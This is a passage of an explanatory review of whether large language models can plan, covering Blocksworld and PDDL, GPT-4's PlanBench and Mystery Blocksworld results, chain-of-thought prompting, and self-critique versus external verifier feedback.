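# Evidence for weak explicit planning in large language models, and its bearing on implicit planning

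## What planning means and how it is tested

In artificial intelligence, planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that turns a given situation into a desired one. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, and the field has its own formal language, search programs and a regular competition between those programs. Large language models, which came from outside this field, are neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. From 2022 on, researchers gave these models planning problems and checked the written answers by machine, and the mostly negative findings of a 2023 study of GPT-4 started a long argument. Other researchers looked inside the models to see whether they prepare for words they will write later without writing any plan down. Asking whether failure at written plans is evidence against this hidden preparation requires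 terms from both lines of work.

### Classical planning problems

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) used classical planning problems, in which the planner knows everything about the starting situation and every action has one fixed, known outcome.

Planning problems use facts, such as "block C is on block A", to describe the world. A state is the set of all facts that hold at one moment. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out. Its add effects are the facts it makes true, and its delete effects are the facts it makes false. A problem consists of a start state, a goal and a set of actions. The goal is usually a partial description of a state, so any state that contains the goal facts will do.

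In symbols, an action $a$ is applicable in a state $s$ if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and carrying it out produces the state

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

A sequence of actions is a valid plan if each action is applicable in the state produced by the previous ones and the last state contains every goal fact.

The standard notation for all this is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed for the 1998 planning competition. The domain that matters most here is Blocksworld: some blocks, a table, and a hand that can hold one block at a time. There are four actions. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack a block on another, or unstack a block from another. In PDDL, unstacking looks like this:

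```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?x) (on ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (on ?x ?y))))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders for blocks. You can take block x off block y if your hand is empty, nothing is on top of x, and x is on y. Afterwards you are holding x and nothing is on top of y. The three effects marked "not", called delete effects, are that your hand is no longer empty, x no longer counts as clear, and x is no longer on y. A planning program treats words like "clear" and "on" as symbols with no meaning, so it would solve the problem just as well if someone replaced them with nonsense words.

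### A problem with three blocks

Suppose C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear; hand empty |
| 1 | unstack C from A | hand holds C; A and B on the table; A and B clear |
| 2 | put down C | A, B and C on the table; all clear; hand empty |
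| 3 | pick up B | hand holds B; A and C on the table; A and C clear |
| 4 | stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table; A and B clear; hand empty |
| 5 | pick up A | hand holds A; B on C; C on the table; B clear |
| 6 | stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on the table; A clear; hand empty |

An obvious strategy is to achieve the two parts of the goal one after the other, but this fails even though the problem looks trivial.

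A planner that starts with "A on B" can achieve it directly in four actions, by unstacking C, putting it down, picking up A and stacking it on B. B then has to go onto C, but it can't be moved while A is on top of it. The planner therefore puts A back on the table, stacks B on C, and stacks A on B again, for ten actions in all. The teaching notes *Blocks World* derive the six-action plan from this longer one by cancelling the steps that undo each other.

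Starting with "B on C" is no better. Both blocks are clear at the start, so the planner can achieve this subgoal in two actions. But A, the block it has to move next, is then at the bottom of a tower, under C and B. To reach A, the planner must take the tower apart, which undoes the subgoal. The shortest way to finish from there again brings the total to ten actions.

The six-action plan interleaves work on the two subgoals. It clears A so that A can later go on B, then puts B on C, and finally puts A on B. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) uses this problem, known as Sussman's anomaly, as a standard example of an interaction in which achieving one goal has the side effect of denying another. Delete effects cause this interaction. Without them, nothing achieved could be undone, so the order of the subgoals would not matter.

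### Checking a plan and finding one

Checking a plan is mechanical. A verifier such as VAL, which Valmeekam and colleagues used, begins at the start state and goes through the plan action by action. It tests each action's preconditions and, if they hold, applies the action's effects. It then checks whether the final state satisfies the goal.

A plan can therefore fail in two ways. If a plan for the three-block problem begins by picking up A, the verifier stops at step 1 and reports an unmet precondition, because A is not clear. If the plan is only to unstack C, put it down, pick up A and stack A on B, every action works but the goal fact "B on C" is missing at the end. The verifier accepts any plan that works, however unusual or roundabout, because it does not compare the answer with a reference solution. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests for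 language models, gives an example in which a six-action answer counts as correct although the reference plan has four actions.

Finding a plan is harder, because the number of possible states grows quickly. Three blocks allow 22 states, counting those in which the hand holds a block, and ten blocks allow more than 100 million. A classical planner is a search program that handles this without a language model. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes a well-known example in detail. Fast Downward translates a problem written in PDDL into a more compact form, then searches forward from the start state, generating the states that each applicable action leads to. A heuristic, which is a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, determines which state the program examines next.

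One common way to get such an estimate is to ignore the actions' delete effects and count the actions that the simplified problem needs. The three-block problem takes six actions, but the simplified version takes five, because the hand stays "empty" whatever it holds and there is no need to put C down.

The heuristic can also mislead. Only two actions are possible at the start, unstacking C and picking up B. The simplified problem still needs five actions after unstacking C, but only four after picking up B. A search that always follows the lowest estimate therefore picks up B and stacks it on C, which is the "B on C first" mistake. The only possible action from there is to take B off again, which leads to a state the program has already visited, so it abandons the branch and goes back to unstacking C. The search still succeeds because the program keeps a record of untried alternatives.

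Satisficing planning means finding any valid plan, while optimal planning means finding a plan with the lowest total action cost, which is a shortest plan if every action costs the same. The International Planning Competition runs separate optimal and satisficing tracks for numeric problems in 2026, as it did for classical problems in 2023 (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023, *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*).

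Some programs cover part of the ground between the two. LAMA, which won the satisficing track in 2008, first looks for any plan as fast as it can and then keeps searching for cheaper ones until it runs out of states or someone stops it. Richter and Westphal (2014), in *The LAMA Planner*, explain that the later searches rank states by

$$f' = w \cdot h + g,$$

where $g$ is the cost of reaching the state, $h$ is the estimate of what remains, and $w$ is a weight. A large $w$ favours states that look close to the goal. LAMA lowers $w$ from one search to the next, so that the cost already spent counts for more. It also uses landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan. "A is clear" is a landmark in the three-block problem, since no plan can move A before C is off it.

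In Blocksworld, optimal planning is much harder than satisficing planning. Any solvable problem can be solved by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up, which, as Gupta and Nau point out, takes at most two moves per block. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so the running time of every known method that always finds one can grow very rapidly with the number of blocks.

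The three-block problem, however, is an easy case. Gupta and Nau attribute the difficulty of hard cases to deadlocks, in which blocks stand in each other's way (or a block in its own) and one has to go to the table temporarily. When many deadlocks overlap, it is hard to tell which blocks to move aside. Sussman's anomaly contains no deadlocks, and their simple procedure solves it optimally. The minimum is six actions. All three blocks start in the wrong place (C because it stands on A, which itself has to move), so each must move at least once, and a move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to set it down.

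The question of whether a language model can plan covers at least two tests of quite different difficulty. *PlanBench* has separate tasks for finding any valid plan and for finding an optimal one.

### Putting the problem to a language model

In Valmeekam and colleagues' 2023 setup, the model receives a text prompt with the rules of the domain, written in either PDDL or ordinary English, followed by the start state and the goal. A zero-shot prompt contains only that, while a one-shot prompt adds a different problem with a valid plan for it. When the model answers in English, a program translates each line into a formal action ("put down the blue block" becomes a put-down action with one block), and VAL checks the result. If the program cannot extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong.

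Experimenters can also ask for a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before or alongside its answer. In the 2023 version, the example in the prompt gave the state before each action, why the action was applicable, and the state after it. This is roughly the table above written in sentences. The model was told to answer in the same form.

Reasoning models, which became common after OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, write a long chain of thought without needing such an example. Their developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that lead to good results, such as a correct final answer.

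### Explicit and implicit planning

The plans discussed so far are all written in the model's output. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tests for hidden plans in rhyming and question answering, and separates two kinds of planning by where the plan is represented. Planning is explicit if the plan is represented in the model's output, as in a Blocksworld solution or a plan laid out in a chain of thought. It is implicit if the plan is represented in the hidden activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes each token.

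Their definitions split planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents some property of a later token early in the text. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the tokens in between. Suppose a model is about to answer a question with "elephant". Forward planning would mean that its activations at the end of the question already encode "elephant", and backward planning would mean that it writes "an" rather than "a" because of that representation. The planning counts as successful only if the early representation causally influences the later word and the words in between make that word more likely.

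The two literatures use the word "goal" differently. In a planning problem, the goal is a condition on the world, and reaching it may take many actions whose effects interfere with each other. For Maar and colleagues, the goal is one or more tokens that the model will produce, and only the text leading up to them has to fit them.

The claim that a model can plan explicitly and the claim that it plans implicitly need different evidence. Researchers can test explicit planning by running a verifier on the output, without knowing what happened inside the network. Output alone cannot show whether a model planned implicitly. A model that writes "an elephant" may have represented "elephant" before it wrote "an", or it may have written "an" for some other reason and then picked a noun to match. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the activations at the early position and see whether the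 later word and the words in between change too. Similarly, a verifier can confirm that all six steps of a Blocksworld plan work, but not whether the model's activations represented something like "stack A on B" when it wrote "unstack C from A".

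## GPT-4 on Blocksworld and Logistics in 2023

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues gave GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, 500 Blocksworld problems in one-shot prompts (*Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, June 2022). GPT-3 solved three.

Some other tasks in the same collection required much less than planning. In one, the new problem was the example problem with its goal facts reordered, so copying the example plan was enough, but GPT-3 failed on 113 of 500. In another, the new problem stated the goal in more detail than the example did. Copying was again enough, and GPT-3 failed on 390. One printed answer from that task gives the four correct actions and then four more, the first of which takes a red block off an orange block it was never on.

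Despite the title, Valmeekam and colleagues did not rule out that a language model could do this well. They wanted a benchmark that others could run on later models. Their interim paper added a second version of GPT-3 and the open-source model BLOOM, and reported an average success rate of about 3%. The group ran its tests again after GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

### What PlanBench asks

*PlanBench*, which grew out of the 2022 tests, contains about 26,250 prompts and asks eight kinds of question. Valmeekam and colleagues reported these scores for GPT-4 on plain Blocksworld, with prompts in English:

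| Kind of question | What the model has to do | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Find any valid plan | 206/600 |
| Cost-optimal planning | Find a cheapest plan | 198/600 |
| Plan verification | Decide whether a given plan works and, if not, name what goes wrong | 352/600 |
| Reasoning about plan execution | Give the state that results from a list of actions | 191/600 |
| Replanning | Make a new plan after something unexpected happens halfway through the old one | 289/600 |
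| Plan generalisation | Apply the procedure behind an example plan to a new problem | 141/500 |
| Plan reuse | Solve a problem for which the opening part of the example plan is enough | 392/600 |
| Goal reformulation | Solve the example problem again, with the goal facts reordered | 461/600 |
| | The same, with some goal facts left out | 522/600 |
| | The same, with the goal spelled out in full | 348/600 |

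Only plan generation and cost-optimal planning are planning problems proper. The other six kinds test abilities that a planner might need along the way.

GPT-4 scored lower at executing plans than at finding them, which is surprising because execution requires no search. It received a start state and a list of actions, all of which could be carried out, and had to write down the final state. The scoring is strict, since one wrong fact makes the whole answer wrong, and the example in the prompt went straight from the actions to the final state without any steps in between. Even so, some of GPT-4's planning failures probably came from losing track of where the blocks were rather than from failures of search.

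Goal reformulation needs even less planning, because the answer is already in the prompt. GPT-4 failed on 252 of 600 problems when the goal was fully stated. An older model, InstructGPT-3, did slightly better on both that version and the version with the goal reordered.

### The scores in English and PDDL

For the main study, Valmeekam and colleagues used 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and 200 Logistics problems. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within a city, and airplanes carry them between cities. Each city has one truck and one airport.

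GPT-4 answered each prompt once, at temperature 0. At this setting a model always picks the most probable next token, so a second run should give the same answer. VAL checked the answers. GPT-4 solved the following numbers of problems (a dash means that the study gives no result):

| Domain | English, one-shot | English, zero-shot | English, chain of thought | PDDL, one-shot | PDDL, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
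| Blocksworld | 206/600 | 210/600 | 214/600 | 75/600 | 106/600 |
| Logistics | 28/200 | 15/200 | – | 28/200 | 11/200 |
| Mystery Blocksworld, misleading names | 26/600 | 1/600 | 54/600 | 17/600 | 3/600 |
| Mystery Blocksworld, random names | 12/600 | 0/600 | – | – | – |

GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems written in plain English, with or without an example and with or without a chain of thought. The three scores differ by at most eight problems out of 600, which chance could easily explain. GPT-4 did worse on Logistics, solving 14% of the problems with an example and 7.5% without one.

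On the one-shot English prompts, GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 Blocksworld problems, compared with 54 for InstructGPT-3.5, 41 for InstructGPT-3, 37 for GPT-3.5 and 6 for GPT-3. This large jump doesn't quite fit the paper's statement that the choice of model "does not seem to have a major effect on this dismal performance", although GPT-4's result was still poor for puzzles with at most five blocks.

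GPT-4 solved only half as many Blocksworld problems in PDDL as in English when the prompt had no example, and about a third as many when it had one. This is odd if GPT-4 is a kind of planner, because PDDL states the rules more exactly than English does and is the only input classical planners take. The PDDL version still used meaningful names, such as "clear" and "on-table", so a change of notation was enough to lose many of the solutions.

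Valmeekam and colleagues also compared the problems that GPT-4 solved with the whole set. Problems with short optimal plans were apparently no easier for GPT-4 than problems with long ones. They explain that a language model predicts the next token in the same way whatever the problem, so a problem that is hard for a planner need not be hard for the model. This is evidence against GPT-4 using a search that gets slower or less reliable with depth. It is also evidence against the simpler hypothesis that GPT-4 plans correctly but has a fixed chance of error at every step, since long plans would then fail more often. However, with three to five blocks, the plans don't vary much in length.

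The abstract gives GPT-4's average success rate as about 12% "across the domains". This average includes the renamed "Mystery" problems, which outnumber the plain ones, so it is not the success rate on ordinary planning problems. Across all the one-shot and zero-shot tests in English, GPT-4 solved 498 of 4,000 problems, or just over 12%. It solved 416 of 1,200 in Blocksworld (35%), 43 of 400 in Logistics (11%) and 39 of 2,400 in Mystery Blocksworld (1.6%). The average therefore depends mostly on how many Mystery problems are included.

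### The same problems under other names

Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with different words. In the version with misleading names, picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", stacking "overcome" and unstacking "feast". A clear block is "province", a block on the table is "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", holding a block is "pain", and one block being on another becomes "craves". The unstack action, written in PDDL, then looks like this:

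```
(:action feast
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (harmony) (province ?x) (craves ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (pain ?x) (province ?y)
               (not (harmony)) (not (province ?x)) (not (craves ?x ?y))))
```

The three-block problem with C on A now starts with "c craves a". Objects a and b are planet, b and c are province, and there is harmony. The goal is that a craves b and b craves c. The six-action plan carries over word for word:

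| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| unstack C from A | feast c from a |
| put down C | succumb c |
| pick up B | attack b |
| stack B on C | overcome b from c |
| pick up A | attack a |
| stack A on B | overcome a from b |

In the version with random names, the names of actions and facts are strings of 16 letters and digits, such as "xptxjrdkbi3pqsqr" for unstack. The prompt gives the full rules in both versions, so it contains everything needed to find the plan, and the renaming makes no difference to a classical planner.

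Mystery Blocksworld disguises Blocksworld problems using an idea from the 1998 planning competition. *The 1998 AI Planning Systems Competition* (McDermott, 2000) reports that five planning systems took part. McDermott built some of the test domains, including the mystery domain, which consisted of disguised Logistics problems. Its objects and actions had what *AIPS Competitions*, a short history of the early contests, calls "semantically useless names". Valmeekam and colleagues say the purpose was to check whether the planners were domain-independent, meaning that they worked from the rules alone and not from tricks their programmers had put in for familiar domains.

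Changing the names in Blocksworld sharply lowered GPT-4's score. With misleading names, it solved 26 of 600 problems when the prompt included an example and one when it didn't. With random names, it solved 12 with an example and none without. In plain Blocksworld, the example had made no difference, but here nearly all the successes came from prompts that included one.

When the names were misleading, chain of thought raised the number of problems solved from 26 to 54 out of 600. The paper describes this as no significant improvement, and 91% of the problems did remain unsolved. But a doubling across that many problems is unlikely to be chance, and there was no similar increase in plain Blocksworld.

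The appendix prints one four-block problem in all three vocabularies, which shows what went wrong in that case. Red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan is to unstack yellow from orange, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on red. When the problem was in plain English, GPT-4 wrote a valid plan, although it also took red off blue unnecessarily.

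With random names, GPT-4's answer to this problem translates to "unstack red from blue, put down red, pick up yellow, stack yellow on orange." The sequence of verbs is correct, but every action has the wrong blocks. The plan fails at the third step because yellow is not on the table, and the last action would only put yellow back where it started. The example in the prompt used the same sequence of verbs. GPT-4 seems to have taken the sequence from the example and filled in the blocks without checking them against the rules.

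The chain-of-thought answer with misleading names contains a different mistake. GPT-4 first copied the state correctly, listing only b and c (the blue and orange blocks) as planet. It then gave "planet object d" as a reason it could attack d, which means picking up the yellow block from the table. After five more actions, it wrote that the goal was satisfied and the plan was valid.

### What the drop shows

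Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes came from "pattern matching rather than reasoning". They argued that a planner uses only the structure of the problem, which renaming doesn't change, so GPT-4's failure after the renaming meant that it had not been planning before.

GPT-4 solved far fewer problems with the new names. If it had worked only from the rules in the prompt, the names would have made no difference, so most of its successes in plain Blocksworld depended on what the words mean.

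GPT-4 may still have planned in the plain version, even though its score dropped after renaming. Suppose someone writes a program only for Blocksworld, with the meanings of "on" and "clear" built in. It would solve all 600 plain problems by taking every tower apart and rebuilding, but it would score zero on Mystery Blocksworld because it has no definition of "craves". This program plans, but only in one domain. McDermott wanted to know whether the planners of 1998 were domain-independent. A drop after renaming shows that a system is not, but it doesn't show whether the system plans in the domain it knows.

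At least two explanations fit the drop. GPT-4 may have seen many block-stacking problems in its training text and produced answers that resembled their solutions. Or it may have used the English words to represent blocks on a table, worked out moves from that representation (rather unreliably), and been unable to build the same representation from "province" and "harmony". The second explanation involves something that deserves to be called planning, while the first involves much less planning, or none.

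One way to tell them apart would be to ask easier questions about the renamed domain. If GPT-4 can't even give the result of a single "feast" action, it is failing at something more basic than planning. *PlanBench* includes both renamed domains and execution questions, but Valmeekam and colleagues published only plan-generation scores for the renamed domains.

The new names may also hurt performance for reasons unrelated to planning. "Attack" and "feast" have associations that could mislead the model. GPT-4 did even worse with random strings, which have no such associations, so misleading associations are probably not the main cause. However, a 16-character random string splits into many tokens, and the model has to keep several such strings apart and copy them exactly.

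Other evidence in the paper, such as the copied sequence of verbs, supports the pattern-matching view more directly. The researchers also retested InstructGPT-3 only on problems it had solved, using a different worked example in the prompt, and it failed many of them. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because some of the original successes must have been lucky. But a planner's success should not depend on which example it is shown.

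So the renaming test supports the claim that GPT-4 could not plan from unfamiliar rules. For plain Blocksworld, the stronger evidence is that GPT-4 failed on two thirds of the problems, whatever method it used.

### Training, looser scoring and people

More practice helped GPT-3 a great deal but didn't make it a reliable planner. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned the model (trained it further) using a set of 1,000 other Blocksworld problems with their solutions, a fifth of which they held back for validation. It then solved 122 of the 600 test problems, up from 6 when it had only a single example in its prompt. They describe the effect of fine-tuning as limited, since about 80% of the problems remained unsolved.

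Another objection is that VAL is too strict and rejected many plans with only small flaws. The researchers rescored GPT-4's Blocksworld plans under looser rules. One version ignored the actions' delete effects. Another ignored their preconditions, so that every action was always possible. With both changes, a plan for the three-block problem passes if it contains "stack A on B" and "stack B on C" in any order, whatever else it contains.

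About 39% of the plans failed even this test. They lacked an action to achieve at least one part of the goal, so reordering their steps would not have fixed them. The other plans included actions to achieve every part of the goal, but many violated a precondition or undid an earlier result.

To test whether people find these problems easy, the researchers recruited 50 participants on Prolific, a website for paid studies, and gave each of them one problem drawn at random from the 600. Participants first read the same description of the rules that GPT-4 was given and worked through an example. Of the 50, 39 (78%) wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal, although participants had not been asked for optimal plans. The other 11 plans each included an action that could not be carried out. In a second study, 39 of 49 people working without help (80%) succeeded.

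A sample of 50 is small, but the gap between 78% and 34% is far too wide to be due to chance. However, the participants and GPT-4 worked under different conditions. The instructions recommended pen and paper, and participants could sketch the blocks, try a plan and start again before submitting. They also earned a 50-cent bonus for a valid plan and lost 50 cents for an invalid one. With the one-shot prompt, GPT-4 wrote its answer directly, one action at a time. The chain-of-thought prompt gave it some room for working, but only in a fixed format that went forward through a single plan.

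The bigger gap is that no participant saw Mystery Blocksworld. The argument from renaming assumes that new names won't hinder anyone who can really plan. That is true of a classical planner, but it is a guess about people. Someone told that objects a and b are "planet" and that c "craves" a may well make many more mistakes, at least until they notice that the problem describes blocks on a table. If people's scores also fell sharply, GPT-4's drop would be much weaker evidence about whether it plans. If they stayed near 78%, the case against GPT-4 would be stronger than the paper could make it. The paper also has no human baseline for Logistics or for the PDDL prompts.

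### GPT-4's plans as raw material

A plan that fails can still be useful to something that can repair it. LPG is a planner that starts from a complete but possibly faulty plan and removes the flaws one after another until the plan works. Valmeekam and colleagues started it from GPT-4's one-shot English plans, from an empty plan, and from a random plan of the same length as GPT-4's. LPG needed the following numbers of search steps on average:

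| Domain | Empty plan | Random plan | GPT-4's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Logistics | 77.5 | 144.4 | 51.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.5 | 16.1 |

In the plain domains, LPG's search was clearly shorter when it started from GPT-4's plans instead of an empty plan. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's plans were slightly worse starting points than an empty plan. The finished plans were longer when LPG started from GPT-4's version (10.8 actions in Blocksworld, against 8.5 from an empty plan).

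About a third of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans were already valid and left LPG with nothing to repair, which lowers the average number of steps. If those plans took no steps, the rest took about 13.5 on average, not far below 15.8, so the failed plans may have helped only a little. In Logistics, only 14% of GPT-4's plans were valid, so most of the saving must have come from invalid plans that were partly right.

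GPT-4's plans did not help people. Of the 48 participants in the second study who could see a plan suggested by GPT-4, 33 submitted a valid plan, compared with 39 of the 49 who worked alone. Neither this difference nor the differences in time and mental effort were statistically significant. Three people accepted an incorrect suggestion as correct.

GPT-4 did much better when it could use VAL's error reports to repair its own plans. The researchers took 50 problems per domain that GPT-4 had failed with the one-shot prompt. They then prompted it with VAL's report, which named the unmet precondition or the missing goal fact, and let it try again for up to 15 rounds.

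With feedback from VAL, GPT-4 solved 41 of the 50 Blocksworld problems and 35 of the 50 Logistics problems, after between three and four rounds on average. If the 50 Blocksworld problems were typical of all its failures in that domain, GPT-4 and VAL together would solve nearly nine in ten of the 600. VAL only checks plans, so it can't do the planning and lead the model to the answer, as a human giving feedback might.

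The printed Logistics dialogue shows how uneven the repairs were. An airplane and two packages start at the same airport, and the goal is to get both packages to the other city. GPT-4 only had to load the packages, fly and unload them. But in the worked example the airplane first had to fly off to fetch a package, and GPT-4 began its first plan with that same flight, which left the packages behind. VAL rejected this plan and the next four, which all began with the same flight, and the third was identical to the first. The sixth plan loaded the packages before takeoff and was valid.

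In Mystery Blocksworld, feedback led GPT-4 to a correct plan in only 5 of the 50 problems. In the printed dialogue, GPT-4 tried six plans for the four-block problem, then stated that the goal was impossible and kept repeating this until the rounds ran out. Its sixth plan would have worked without the third and fourth actions, which put the blue block on top of the red one.

The rules printed with that dialogue also contain an error. After "overcome", the stacked object should become "province", meaning it is clear. The printed rule instead makes it "pain", meaning the hand is still holding it, and the next line makes that same fact false. The rules elsewhere in the appendix are correct. If GPT-4 received the faulty text in the feedback experiment, its score of 5 out of 50 may be too low, though it is hard to say by how much.

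The experiment did not test GPT-4 when it was told only that its plan was wrong. The details in VAL's reports may therefore have helped GPT-4 solve the 41 and 35 rescued problems, or it may have solved them mostly because it had up to 15 more attempts. The same group later tested whether GPT-4 could replace VAL and criticise its own plans.

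## Asking the model to show its steps or check its own plan

GPT-4 did much better with VAL's help, but VAL can only run once someone has written the domain in PDDL. Researchers also tried two methods that need no outside program. One puts solved problems in the prompt with every step explained, so the model can work through a new problem the same way. The other has the model check and revise its own plan.

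### Worked examples in the prompt

The chain-of-thought prompt of 2023 made almost no difference in plain Blocksworld. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested whether more specific instructions would help. They compared five prompts, from the most general to the most specific:

- The sentence "let's think step by step", without any example.
- The 2023 format, which tracks the state from action to action and suits any PDDL domain.
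- A procedure for all of Blocksworld: take every tower apart, then build the required towers.
- A stacking procedure, for problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower.
- The same stacking procedure, but only for towers in alphabetical order (A, then B, then C).

Stechly and colleagues tested each prompt on the range of problems it should cover, and only the prompts with the narrowest ranges helped much.

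They then compared prompts on the same 261 stacking problems, which are about as easy as planning gets. The model only has to find the bottom block and then stack the others in the order that the goal gives. The stacking examples used towers of two and three blocks, while the test towers had up to 20. The models solved the following shares:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
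| No example | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| 2023 format | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Procedure for all of Blocksworld | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Stacking examples without steps | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Stacking procedure | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

GPT-4 scored 8.8% when the stacking examples contained only plans, and 59.3% when they also explained the procedure.

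The paper's results don't fit its claim that only the most specific of these prompts kept anything like this improvement. GPT-4 solved 51.3% with the general Blocksworld procedure, and Claude 3 Opus did clearly better with the general procedure than with the specific one. This is still a modest kind of generality, because when all the blocks are already on the table, the general procedure has nothing to take apart and is the same as the stacking procedure.

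The results for taller towers are stronger evidence. Accuracy dropped steeply as the towers grew, whichever prompt the models had, and worked examples helped only with towers of a few blocks. Building a tower of 20 blocks takes the same procedure as building a tower of three, repeated more times. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models had matched the pattern of the examples instead of learning the procedure, and that this matching works only when a new problem looks enough like the examples.

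A model that had learned the procedure but sometimes slipped would also do worse on tall towers. If it places each block correctly with probability $p$, it completes a tower of $n$ blocks with probability

$$p^{\,n-1}.$$

With $p = 0.95$, that is 90% for three blocks and 38% for 20.

Stechly and colleagues tested this explanation in arithmetic, where models had to simplify expressions such as 3/(9-(5+(1))) one operation at a time. They built the expressions so that every intermediate result was a single digit, which leaves only 118 possible one-step calculations. Five models, including GPT-4, got all 118 right. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy when given worked examples still fell as the expressions got longer, so the researchers ruled out accumulated errors. But a model simplifying a long expression also has to find the innermost bracket and copy the rest correctly, and errors could still accumulate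 in those steps, which the 118 calculations don't test.

Another task was to join the last letters of a list of words. GPT-4-Turbo scored 10% when it answered directly, 51% with correct worked examples, 48% with incorrect ones, and 53% with only the prompt "let's think step by step". So the model gained a lot from writing out steps but apparently nothing from the examples' content. On long lists, its answers tended to contain the right letters but in the wrong order or the wrong number.

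In a coin-flipping task, by contrast, the worked examples remained effective on problems much longer than the examples themselves. The model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had flipped it or left it alone. GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes on problems with up to four steps, and its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31 steps.

These experiments show that worked examples did not give the models a procedure they could run reliably regardless of length. They don't show whether the models were copying a pattern or following the procedure but making mistakes.

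### GPT-4 as its own critic

The argument for having a model criticise its own plans is that checking a plan is easier than finding one. A model that can't reliably find a plan might still recognise a bad one, and could then try again. The Arizona State group doubted this because they thought a task that is easier for a planner isn't necessarily easier for a language model.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 wrote a plan for each of 100 Blocksworld problems. It then received a second prompt containing the rules, the problem and the plan, and judged whether the plan was correct. If GPT-4 rejected the plan, its criticism went into the next planning prompt. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved a plan or after 15 rounds.

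GPT-4 solved 40 problems on its first attempt, 55 with self-criticism and 88 when VAL checked its plans. The main fault in self-criticism was that GPT-4 approved invalid plans. Of the 100 final plans it produced this way, 45 were invalid, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of those, a false positive rate of 84%.

That rate overstates how often GPT-4 approves invalid plans. The loop stops as soon as GPT-4 approves any plan, so nearly all the final plans are approved ones. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) measured the same error on 500 separate Blocksworld plans. GPT-4 approved 64 of the 345 invalid plans (19%) and rejected 24 of the 155 valid ones (15%).

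The two rates are compatible because a checker that rejects most invalid plans will still probably approve one if it checks enough of them. If GPT-4 has a 19% chance of approving an invalid plan and produces an invalid plan in each of 15 rounds, the chance that it approves at least one is about 95%, assuming the rounds are independent.

The later study also covered Mystery Blocksworld and two other puzzles. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. GPT-4 solved the following numbers of problems out of 100:

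| Method | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Game of 24 | Graph colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 55 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Verifier reports only right or wrong | 60 | 10 | 36 | 38 |
| Verifier reports the first error | 87 | 8 | 38 | 37 |
| Verifier reports all errors | 83 | 6 | – | 34 |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts, with a verifier | 68 | 9 | 28 | 40 |
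| Up to 25 fresh attempts, with a verifier | 72 | 14 | 42 | 44 |

Blocksworld was the only domain in which self-criticism helped. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 had the opposite fault from the one in the first study. It rejected 100 of 103 valid plans, though it approved only two of 397 invalid ones. Its overall accuracy as a checker was 79.6%, barely above the 79.4% that a program rejecting every plan would score. A loop with such a checker discards correct plans and continues until it runs out of rounds.

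In the last two rows, GPT-4 received the same prompt every time, without its earlier attempts or any criticism. The verifier's only role was to stop the process when an answer was right. Stechly and colleagues point out that this setup kept most of the benefit, and conclude that the content of the feedback matters little.

That holds for three of the four domains, but not for plain Blocksworld. There, GPT-4 solved 60 problems when told only that its plan was wrong, and 87 when VAL also identified the first error. Even with 25 fresh attempts, it solved only 72. The first study found a smaller gap (37 of 50 against 43 of 50), which could have been due to chance. So VAL's reports in the original 2023 experiment probably helped both by giving GPT-4 more attempts and by showing it what to fix.

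### More examples and more training

The first reply, Google DeepMind's *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024), put far more solved problems into the prompt. Each example gave a problem and its plan without explaining the steps. The problems had three to seven blocks, and a verifier scored the answers but gave the models no feedback.

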